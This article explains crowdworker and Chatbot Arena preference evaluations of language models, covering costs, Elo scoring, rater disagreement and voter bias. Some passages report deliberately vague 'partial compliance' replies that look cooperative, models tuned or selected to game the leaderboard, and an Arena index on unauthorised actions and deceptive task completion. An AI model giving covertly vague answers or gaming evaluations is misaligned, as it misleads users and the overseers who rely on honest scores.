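# Cost, noise and bias in crowdworker evaluations of language models

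## What did Anthropic ask crowdworkers to do, and what does such a test cost?

Human preference evaluation compares language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person reads two answers to the same request, from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these votes and use them to score each model. Developers use human judges because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as advice, an email or an explanation of a tax form, has no single correct answer that a program could check. Many of the voters are crowdworkers, who do short tasks for pay through an online platform or a contractor.

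Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how the company, which develops Claude, was testing its models in October of that year. Its human evaluations were "mainly (but not entirely)" A/B tests in which crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with two models and selected the response that was more helpful or more harmless. For harmlessness, Anthropic encouraged them to red-team the models, which means trying to provoke harmful answers. The company then used the votes to rank its models. It liked the method because it made this ranking possible and because a conversation is closer to real use than an exam is.

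Anthropic also named three difficulties. The tests are expensive and slow. Their results can change with traits of the raters, such as creativity, motivation and the ability to spot flaws in a system. Helpfulness also conflicts with harmlessness, because a model can avoid harm by replying "sorry, I can't help you with that", and Anthropic had no number to mark the right balance.

### Two answers at every turn

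Most of the procedural detail comes from a year earlier, when Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described how Anthropic collected votes, both to train its models and to compare them. A session went like this:

1. The crowdworker types a message. It can be a question, an editing job or anything else that works in text.
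2. Two answers appear. When the aim is to compare two models, each model supplies one.
3. The worker picks the more helpful and honest answer or, when red-teaming, the more harmful one.
4. The conversation continues from the chosen answer, and the worker writes the next message.

A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers excluded votes at the weakest setting from their datasets, so the data contain no ties, and gave all the other votes equal weight.

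In step 4, workers build on the better answer in a helpfulness conversation, which tends to improve as it goes on, and on the more harmful answer in a red-teaming conversation, which gets worse. Bai and colleagues set up red-teaming this way so that workers could fully trick a model. They later concluded that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let the conversation follow the better answer.

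The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect much fact-checking.

Anthropic first recruited US-based workers with the "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them supplied about 80% of the data. Instead of vetting everyone, the researchers read those workers' conversations and kept the workers who wrote well, because they conjectured that people who write interesting messages are also better judges of the replies. They did not select workers for agreeing with one another or with the researchers. They also hired on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, where paying by the hour made it easier to encourage careful work. The MTurk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the datasets (a separate figure from the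 80% above).

Anthropic's worry about who the raters are applied to this test, because its scores largely reflected the preferences of about two dozen Americans who wrote well.

### From votes to scores

Counting votes gives a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's. With many models a table of win rates gets unwieldy. Bai and colleagues therefore fitted one number per model, an Elo score, after the rating system that chess players use. Only the gap between two scores matters:

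win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Here the gap is the first model's score minus the second's. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 400 points gives ten wins for every loss, or about 91%. The same formula also runs backwards, from a win rate to a gap:

gap = 400 × log10(win rate / (1 − win rate))

Take a comparison from the 2022 paper. The researchers hired professional writers to compose the replies of a good assistant, and then had crowdworkers compare those replies with a model's. The workers preferred the model about 57% of the time. The odds are 57 to 43, or about 1.33 to 1; the base-10 logarithm of that is 0.122, and 400 times 0.122 is a gap of about 49 points. (Bai and colleagues urge caution about the result itself. Many of the writers' prompts struck them as "softball questions".)

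Elo scores are based on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In it, the log-odds of one language model beating another equal the difference between their scores. One unit of natural log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, which is why the 2022 paper uses 174 as a conversion factor.

The Elo model assumes that all the contestants can be placed on a single scale. If A leads B by 49 points and B leads C by 49, then A has to lead C by 98 and win about 64% of the time. Real votes can break this pattern, and the writers' comparison did. Later in the paper, Bai and colleagues report that the same language model beat the writers 56% of the time, and that a second model, trained for helpfulness alone, beat them 51% of the time. Those rates correspond to leads of about 42 and 7 points, so the first model should score about 35 points above the second. The researchers found the writer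 comparisons "somewhat inconsistent" with their other rankings and drew the writers on their chart as a wide band. They guessed that the writers' prompts differed from what crowdworkers usually ask. If so, a model's Elo score depends on the set of questions used and may not carry over to other questions.

### Noise and bias

Two kinds of error can affect these scores. Noise is error that varies from vote to vote. For example, if two answers are about equally good, a rater might pick one in the morning but the other after lunch. These differences average out over thousands of votes.

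Bias is error that pushes votes in one direction, and collecting more votes doesn't remove it. For example, Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. If one model invents links and the other doesn't, ten thousand more votes from people who never click the links will make the wrong result look more certain.

Good design can sometimes turn a bias into noise. If raters slightly prefer whatever they read first, a model whose answer always comes first gains an advantage in every vote. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether a human-written or a machine-written message was more likely to change somebody's mind. The researchers shuffled the order of the two messages so that this kind of bias would help each side about equally often. Shuffling can't do the same for the broken links, because they are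 part of the answer wherever it appears on the screen.

### What a vote costs

Besides pay, Anthropic lists other expenses and difficulties: the platform or contractor, a custom web interface to its models, careful instructions for the testers, storage and analysis of the data, and the ethical problems of employing crowdworkers. It published no prices, but researchers have reported what they paid in several recent studies.

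The cost of a vote depends mostly on how long the rater takes. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), raters compared pairs of code samples for €14 an hour. The pace in a pilot was about 90 pairs an hour, so each vote cost roughly €0.16. Raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) gives a typical wage, $12 an hour for raters on the crowdwork platform Prolific. At that wage, a seven-minute vote costs about $1.40.

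Asking raters for more than a bare choice can add little to the time and cost, or greatly increase both. In the study with long answers, having raters also mark up passages increased the time by only 9%, to 455 seconds. In the code study, asking for reasons cut the pace from 90 pairs an hour to 6 and raised the price to about €2.50 a pair. The likely explanation is that raters who have just spent seven minutes reading have already worked out most of their reasons, while those who have glanced at two snippets for 40 seconds still have to work them out.

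Developers also pay for votes that they throw away. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) studies a labelling task (working out whether "they" refers to one person or several), but the arithmetic would be the same for a preference test. The crowd's labels cost $40.98 per 100. After the researchers dropped the unreliable workers, whom they still had to pay, the price rose to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Labels from carefully recruited local students cost $68.75 per 100. Whether the crowd is cheaper depends on which labels are counted, since 100 correct labels cost $59.82 from the crowd and $85.13 from the students.

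Speed is the more dependable advantage of using crowdworkers. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), another labelling study, crowdworkers finished each round within two days, at £0.41 per example with three people labelling each one, while students took several weeks. Collecting conversations takes longer because workers have to write messages as well as judge replies. In the last phase of the 2022 project, Anthropic gathered 22,000 helpfulness comparisons in about five weeks, while putting out new versions of its models roughly every week.

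An expert's time costs far more than a crowdworker's. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,069 judgements of legal work from practising attorneys. About half were pairwise votes and the rest were scores against a checklist. The votes took less than half as long as the scores. The researchers valued the work at $48,500, or about $16 a judgement. This value is imputed because many of the lawyers worked for free. They priced time from partner law firms at $1,000 an hour and time that came through the data company Snorkel AI at $125, so five minutes of the same work costs about $83 at one rate and $10 at the other.

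Medical experts can cost even more. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of labelling by oncologists at up to $500 an hour, on tasks that sometimes take several hours. By contrast, *RAVEL* (2026) reports paying "experts in writing", all with at least a bachelor's degree, $10 to score a set of nine texts, or about $1.11 a text. Readers therefore can't tell much about what raters know or cost from the word "expert" in a description of an evaluation.

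Red-teaming also exposes raters to harmful text, which none of these budgets account for. The 2022 procedure did this by design. Workers provoked the model, read two replies, chose the worse one and continued the conversation from it. Anthropic's datasets from that project include about 44,000 such comparisons. Bai and colleagues warned workers that they might meet upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. Researchers still take similar steps. In *I understand your perspective*, they warned raters about topics such as violence and suicide before asking for consent, and let them drop out at any point. These warnings show that researchers take the risk seriously, but not how often or how badly raters are harmed. Without measuring that, a developer can't weigh the exposure against the value of the votes.

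### Voters who work for free access

Chatbot Arena does not pay its raters. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Chatbot Arena* as a free public website that opened in April 2023. (The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.) A visitor types any request, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until they can pick a winner. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

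The site attracted voters by offering free use of more than 50 models, including commercial ones such as GPT-4 and Claude. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, compared with the 143 users that Chiang and colleagues count in Anthropic's published dataset. Each model had about 8,000 votes on average. At the prices above, 8,000 votes would cost about €1,200 for quick looks at code, $11,000 for long answers and $126,000 for judgements by lawyers, excluding the cost of building an interface and discarding bad raters.

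The site's scoring is close to Anthropic's. The site first published Elo scores, but Chiang and colleagues replaced them with Bradley–Terry scores because these are better suited to statistical estimation. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, while an Elo rating in chess changes after each game and so depends on the order of the games.

Arena's *$100M in eight months*, from June 2026, reports that the site has since grown to more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. Conversations outnumber votes by more than eight to one, partly because visitors can also chat with a single model, which involves no vote. Unpaid visitors can also leave without voting, unlike crowdworkers on a contract, so the votes come only from those who chose to stay.

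LMArena gives its visitors free answers and earns money from model developers and other businesses, to which it began selling a service called AI Evaluations in September 2025. Customers get an analysis of how their models fare with the site's visitors, samples of the underlying feedback that they can check, and agreed delivery dates. According to the investment research firm Sacra, the company's growth depends on how actively the labs are testing and releasing models. Annualised revenue passed $30 million within four months of the launch and $100 million within eight. The second figure is a rate at one moment and could fall, because the income depends on consumption and does not recur like a subscription, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts the company's value at $3.1 billion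 in October 2026.

Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes a ranking by the data-labelling company Scale AI that also uses unpaid voters. A Scale product manager said that contributors see taking part as a perk, because they get free use of models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month.

Free voting therefore shifts the expense more than it eliminates it, since some developers who used to pay raters now pay LMArena, the company that ranks their models. When LMArena launched the paid service, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method regardless of commercial interests and to keep the leaderboard public. That is the company's own assurance, and customers whose models it ranks have obvious reasons to see whether it will bend the promise.

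Arena also provides only part of what Anthropic was paying for. Its visitors make their own requests and vote for the answer they prefer. In the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed, an automatic filter flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe. A developer who wants people to attack a model systematically and say at each turn which reply was worse still has to recruit them, pay them and warn them about what they may read.

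## How much do raters disagree, and do more votes fix it?

Two raters comparing the same two answers often pick different winners. The benefit of collecting more votes depends on whether they disagree because of mistakes, which are noise, or because they want different things from a chatbot.

### Agreement and chance

In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with those of Anthropic's crowdworkers on about 320 pairs of answers. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unusual, because a model trained to predict the crowdworkers' votes did several percentage points worse on it than on the rest of the test data. The contractors OpenAI screened to label data for InstructGPT, a model from the same year, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI hired without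 the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

Experts agreed less often in a newer study, *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which 105 computer science researchers compared research proposals written by AI systems. When at least two researchers judged the same pair, they agreed on how the proposals compared in overall quality 56.8% of the time.

These percentages are hard to compare because raters also agree by luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time. Anthropic's comparisons had no ties, so its 63% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

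(63 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.26

The experts could also call a draw. If they had used the three outcomes equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, and their 56.8% agreement would be about 35% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. By that measure, the experts agreed somewhat more than Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did, despite the lower raw percentage.

Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is probably so much higher than 35% because they counted a tie as half a vote for each side. This makes the disagreement smaller when one expert calls a tie and another picks a winner than when two experts pick opposite winners. If so, the experts mostly disagreed about whether a pair had a winner, and less often about which proposal won.

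Agreement rates also give a rough idea of how often a single rater is wrong. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each rater independently picks it 80% of the time. Two raters are then both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, which is between Anthropic's figure and OpenAI's. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, where the labels had right answers, carefully recruited students got 80.8% right. An error rate of 20% is therefore reasonable to use in calculations, provided that one answer really is better.

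### How many votes a small lead needs

Say that model A gives the better answer to 60% of requests, and raters pick the worse answer 20% of the time. A's win rate will be

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

The errors cut A's lead over an even split from ten percentage points to six. The number of votes needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the developer needs (10/6)², or about 2.8 times, as many votes. A still comes out ahead, and the developer can remove this kind of error by paying for more votes.

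The bill depends mostly on how close the models are. A gap of 10 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%. (Elo gaps come from actual votes, so whatever errors the voters made are already in them.) With n votes, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

This margin falls to 1.44 percentage points, the size of the lead, at about 4,600 votes. Even then, the test has about a 50% chance of producing a clear result, because the measured win rate will fall below the true rate half the time. Raising that chance to 80% (called 80% power) requires replacing the 1.96 with 2.80, which increases the number of votes needed to about 9,500.

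The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, at the $1.40 per vote worked out earlier for long answers. The last row matches the 57% win rate in Anthropic's comparison with professional writers.

| Elo gap | Win rate | Votes for a 95% interval | Votes for 80% power | Cost at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 | 237,000 | $332,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 9,500 | 19,300 | $27,000 |
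| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 | $13,300 |
| 26 | 53.7% | 690 | 1,400 | $2,000 |
| 49 | 57% | 200 | 400 | $560 |

Quicker votes are cheaper. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected preferences to train a scoring model, took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. At those prices, 9,500 votes would cost $950 to $6,650. Collecting them would take three to five weeks at the team's pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At the lawyers' rate of about $16 a judgement, the same number of votes would cost about $150,000.

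The gaps at the top of Chatbot Arena are as small as those in the table that are expensive to detect. On Arena's (2026) text leaderboard dated 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 1,527 points, 7 more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the top ten models are within 26 points of one another. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly copy of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, gives margins of error of ±10 for Carbon, based on 4,255 votes, and ±5 for Argon, based on 28,856. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 7 ± 11 points, which is too uncertain to tell yet which model is ahead. According to IT之家, the top two models in early September, both from Anthropic, were only 2 points apart.

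Enough votes could show which of two closely rated models visitors prefer, but the result might not be very useful. If Carbon's 7-point lead is real, visitors prefer its answer over Argon's 51 times in 100.

### Changing the raters

The margins of error above hold only if the same kind of people keep voting. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines what happens when the kind of voter changes. Its main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons among six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Even the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. To avoid breaking ties arbitrarily, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too.

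The two pools reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these items, counting ties, and named opposite winners on 9.2%, but they ranked the six models in the same order. MT-Bench, a set of conversations that both the benchmark's authors and outside experts had judged, showed a similar pattern. The two groups named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items and also ranked six models identically.

Jha treats the 9.2% as a floor, because items that everyone finds clear are the easier ones. However, noise alone could produce a number like this. Imagine that all the raters share one standard and err 20% of the time. Two of them are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%. Among items where two such pairs are each unanimous, they name opposite winners about 11% of the time:

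(2 × 0.64 × 0.04) / 0.68² = 0.11

So the 9.2% doesn't by itself show that experts and crowdworkers want different things, but the win rates are better evidence. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appeared in an average of about 3,500 comparisons, so random disagreement alone would give a standard deviation of roughly 1 point. Some of the shift is therefore noise, but the rest looks like bias.

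The ranking stayed the same even though the pools differ, mostly because the six models' win rates are far apart. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the lower one gains more on the higher one than the gap between them, and Jha puts the standard deviation of that relative gain at 2.6 points. Jha then spread different numbers of models evenly over the 20-point range between the best and worst win rates. With six models, the gaps are 4 points, each neighbouring pair has about a 6% chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one model moves is 28%. With ten models, the gaps shrink to 2.2 points and the chance that at least one moves rises to 86%. With twenty, it is 99.97%.

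This extrapolation assumes that the shifts are independent across models, roughly follow a bell curve and stay the same size on a longer leaderboard. In support, Jha points out that resampling the real data also displaced a model 28% of the time. But the real leaderboard was not evenly spaced. One pair was only 0.8 points apart, which gives a 38% chance of swapping by the same formula, and applying the formula to all the real gaps gives about 60%. The match between the two 28% figures is therefore partly luck, and 0.86 is best treated as a rough guide. Jha also notes that models on real leaderboards are bunched more tightly than even spacing assumes, which would make swaps more likely.

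Near an even win rate, a difference of 2.6 percentage points corresponds to about 18 Elo points, and Arena's top ten span 26. If Arena's visitors differ from another group of raters by as much as Jha's two pools did, switching to that group could reorder much of the top ten, no matter how many votes each group cast.

Chen and colleagues tested their ranking of research proposals by recomputing it 200 times, each time dropping a random half of the experts. The order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.980 (1 means an identical order). This is good evidence that noise had little effect on the ranking. It can't rule out bias, because all the experts came from the same pool, and experts recruited elsewhere might have had different preferences.

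### What moves a crowded leaderboard

A close ranking can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the votes with the most influence on a ranking, deletes them and recalculates the scores. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two was enough to move one version of GPT-4 past another into first place. The version that moved up had lost those two votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A Bradley–Terry fit gives a strong model a high probability of beating a weak one, so an upset moves the score much more than an ordinary loss.

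Losing two votes at random from 57,477 would almost never matter, but this search looks for the worst case. When Huang and colleagues ran the same search on NBA basketball results, deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team, though that doesn't make basketball ratings useless. The search finds near-ties, which the margin of error should reveal but doesn't always. On some leaderboards, one model stood alone in first place after allowing for the margin of error, but lost that position when the researchers removed a small fraction of the votes.

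MT-Bench's ranking was much harder to change, since replacing its top model required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues think this is because MT-Bench uses expert raters and carefully designed questions. But it also has only six models, and Huang's team found that rankings are harder to change when the gaps between models' scores are wide.

Careless voters are a more ordinary threat. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st and the third stayed 21st. These shifts are noise, because random votes don't favour any model. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, and more votes on them would have made their ranks steadier.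 When the researchers instead introduced bias by giving 10% of the votes to the model they were tracking, each of the three rose at least four places. They could not estimate how many real visitors vote carelessly.

The scoring model can be wrong as well. Arena's 427 models form about 91,000 possible pairs, so its 9.24 million text votes average about 100 a pair. Arena has to infer most match-ups from each model's results against others, using the Bradley–Terry assumption that one score per model is enough to predict them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that it fails for closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied 60.3%.

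Their explanation comes from an old puzzle in choice theory. Someone choosing between two recordings of the same piece compares the few details that differ, so they pick the better one more reliably than its general appeal would suggest. Choosing between either recording and a different kind of music is more a matter of taste. Likewise, two versions of one model give similar answers, so raters can more easily notice an improvement in the newer one.

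Bakshi and colleagues estimated that the predicted log-odds of a win should be multiplied by 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. Multiplying by 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, but with wide margins of error. Related models also tied more often, with ties in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, compared with 35% between unrelated models.

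Correcting for all this barely changes the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how often users will prefer a new version to the old one, because the published scores understate the difference. Direct votes between the two versions avoid this problem. They are also efficient, since a multiplier of 1.37 cuts the number of decisive votes needed by almost half.

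### Error or opinion

All the calculations about noise treat disagreement as error, and sometimes it clearly is. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* had to discard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers on a task where the sentences had correct readings. Disagreement that comes from workers not reading the sentences isn't worth preserving.

Other disagreements persist even when raters are careful or researchers collect more votes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on labelling sexism in Arabic text, recounts earlier work in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and kept disagreeing as researchers collected more ratings. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students who were keen on the subject unlimited time to compare answers to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" The students rated aspects such as reasoning and writing style separately. Their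 agreement ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such votes are not noise. An even split among careful raters is useful evidence that the models do about equally well on that kind of request.

Statisticians have built tools for both views. *STABLEVAL* (2026) contrasts older methods, which try to recover one true label for each item, with newer ones that keep the full spread of answers. The older methods suit questions like whether a link works, but on questions of taste they can hide a split between users. Suppose that model A wins 60% of votes against model B. Everybody might prefer A on six requests in ten, or 60% of people might like A's style every time while the other 40% strongly dislike it. Both cases give A the same lead of about 70 Elo points, but in the second, replacing B with A would make the product worse for two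 users in five.

To tell these cases apart, a developer needs several people's votes on the same answers, and several votes from each person. Many datasets lack them. Of the four that Jha examined, one had a single rater per conversation and another included only averaged scores. Arena has the same limitation, because visitors write their own requests and nobody else judges the answers they see. Bakshi and colleagues therefore can't tell from Arena's data whether closely related models get lopsided votes because their differences are easy to spot or because different groups of voters care about different qualities.

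## What do votes reward besides a better answer?

A model that refuses every request would win nearly every vote on which answer is more harmless, but it would be useless. Anthropic's researchers described this conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022. Collecting more votes doesn't resolve it, because careful raters may still disagree about whether the refusal or the answer is better.

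### One vote for two qualities

Asking for a single vote on which answer is "better" hides how a model earned its score. Suppose models A and B receive the same 100 requests, ten of them dangerous. A answers all 100, while B refuses the dangerous ones, and raters prefer each refusal to A's answer. A is slightly better on the other 90 requests and wins 50 of them. Each model gets 50 votes, so they look equal even though only A would give out dangerous instructions. The result depends on the mix of requests. If three in 100 are dangerous, about the share an automatic filter flagged in early Chatbot Arena data, A wins 54 to 46.

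Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained preference models, which predict raters' choices, and found that those trained mainly on one quality did "much worse than chance" on the other. Chance is 50%, so these models had learned something that usually led to the wrong choice, perhaps that refusing is always good. Training on both kinds of votes together largely solved this, and larger preference models performed better on the mixture.

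Raters can also judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that they don't have to decide which matters more. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", one of the paper's examples, a rater can rank the thorough reply as more helpful and the refusal as safer.

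Raters agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when they gave a single preference. When they ranked responses separately on helpfulness and safety, they agreed 69.00% and 66.53% of the time, respectively. If chance agreement is 50%, single preferences were 23% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with 38% for helpfulness and 33% for safety. Some of the disagreement in ordinary preference tests is therefore probably about how to weigh the two qualities.

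A developer who scores helpfulness and harm separately still has to choose how to balance them. Dai and colleagues trained their model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit that the developer has to set.

### Voting against refusals

Chatbot Arena's visitors give a single overall vote in each comparison, and they rarely give it to a refusal. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from the site. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand to train a classifier that separated ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as having no access to today's gold price. The classifier was 88% accurate on answers it had not seen.

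| Answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethical refusal, request flagged as harmful | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Ethical refusal, request not flagged | 7% | 55% | 38% |

After adjusting for the competing models and the length of their answers, Pasch found that an ethical refusal cut an answer's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and raised its chance of losing by 32. Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of answers, but if ties count as half a vote, a model that refused twice as often would lose about 6 Elo points, nearly the gap between the top two models on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard.

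Many votes against refusals look justified. OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds, and those requests included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Longer refusals did better than shorter ones.

But even when the filter did flag the request, refusals lost about four times as often as they won. These votes may record quite accurately what the visitor wanted, but the people who might be harmed don't get to vote.

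In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people harmless or malicious motives to act out. Participants preferred full compliance whichever motive they had, and those with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than those with harmless ones. The researchers couldn't check how well people stayed in role, so the results are weak evidence about real attackers, but they suggest that developers can't rely on users to reward justified refusals.

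Of the types of refusal, participants minded "partial compliance" least. It gives general information but leaves out anything a person could act on, and it cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. By the researchers' definition, such a reply also "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague" and never openly refuses. Some raters may have liked it because they didn't notice the refusal, in which case they rewarded a model for being less candid.

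A vote against a refusal is more clearly a mistake when the model doesn't know the answer and the other reply is false. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with replies that were true, false or refusals. Participants rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale, so they could partly tell them apart, but they were still much more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when two of the 18 replies were refusals, but had no clear effect when four were.

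Participants disliked each refusal, but the refusals did not significantly change their opinion of the system as a whole. Votes on single answers may therefore exaggerate how much an occasional refusal lowers people's opinion of a model.

Arena now measures some aspects of safety separately. In October 2026, it introduced an Alignment Index for AI agents that covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to its *Product Changelog*. The index doesn't cover refusals of harmful requests, so the preference leaderboard still penalises models for refusing them.

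### Mistakes, length and tone

Raters can only penalise the errors they notice. In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers liked answers with broken web links. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. Their work first appeared in 2023, when models made more obvious mistakes than they do now, but rating hasn't necessarily become easier, because the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

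Wu and Aji also tried scoring several qualities separately. This significantly improved ratings by language models, especially on factual accuracy, but not ratings by crowdworkers. Separate scores help when raters disagree about which qualities matter most, but they can't give raters knowledge they lack.

Length and layout are easier to notice than errors. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. It adds style to the Bradley–Terry model, which otherwise predicts votes from the models' scores alone. With length as the only style feature, the formula is:

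log-odds that A beats B = (A's score − B's score) + w × d

Here d is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by the sum of those lengths. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) give d = 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The fit that produces the scores also estimates the weight w. It can do this because each model's answers vary in length from one request to the next.

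For example, suppose A always writes twice as much as B and wins 60% of the votes between them. The log-odds of a 60% win rate are 0.41. If w is 1, length accounts for 0.33 of that, leaving 0.07 for the difference between the models' scores. A's lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to about 13.

The real correction also covers headers, bold text and lists, but Li and colleagues found that length mattered most. After correction for all four, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

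Style control can't fully separate style from quality, because some answers are longer for good reasons. A maths answer that shows its working is longer than a bare result, and more likely to be correct. If voters reward the correct result, the regression may attribute their votes to length, and the correction will then unfairly lower the scores of models that show their working. Style control can also miss style features that nobody thought to include. A randomised trial in which raters see long and short versions of the same answer would help, and Li and colleagues said they hoped to run such trials.

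Layout is also part of what makes an answer useful. A style-controlled score estimates which model people would prefer if the answers looked alike. That is worth knowing, but users will see each model's answers in that model's own style.

The first version left out tone, among other features. Arena later had a language model label the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points. Some of that lead may have come from differences in model quality, since Arena noted that recent models seemed more expressive than older ones, and they may also have been better. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

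### Picking the winner before release

Developers who know what voters like can build a model to match. They can also enter many versions and release whichever scores best. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 was near the centre of a dispute over the first practice. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". That experimental version was among the models that dropped when Arena adjusted its scores for sentiment and emojis.

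Singh, Nan and colleagues investigated the second method in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), using data on 2 million Arena comparisons that covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main site in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten over three months, and academic labs had tested none.

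Testing many variants raises the best score even if they are all equally good. A standard error is the typical size of the noise in a score, and the usual 95% margin of error is about two standard errors. If noise follows a bell curve, a single score has a 97.4% chance of being less than 1.95 standard errors too high. The chance that this holds for all 27 variants is only

0.974^27 ≈ 0.49

On average, the top score among the 27 variants is about 2.0 standard errors too high. With 3,000 votes per variant, that is roughly 12 or 13 Elo points, about half the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard.

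LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a similar figure, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The same arithmetic gives 14 points for 50 variants, and ties could explain the difference because they make scores less noisy. LMArena calls the boost minimal and correctly points out that it fades as new visitors vote on the released model, but this takes time. If 3,000 test votes stay in the pool, 2,000 new ones reduce a 12-point excess only to about 7.

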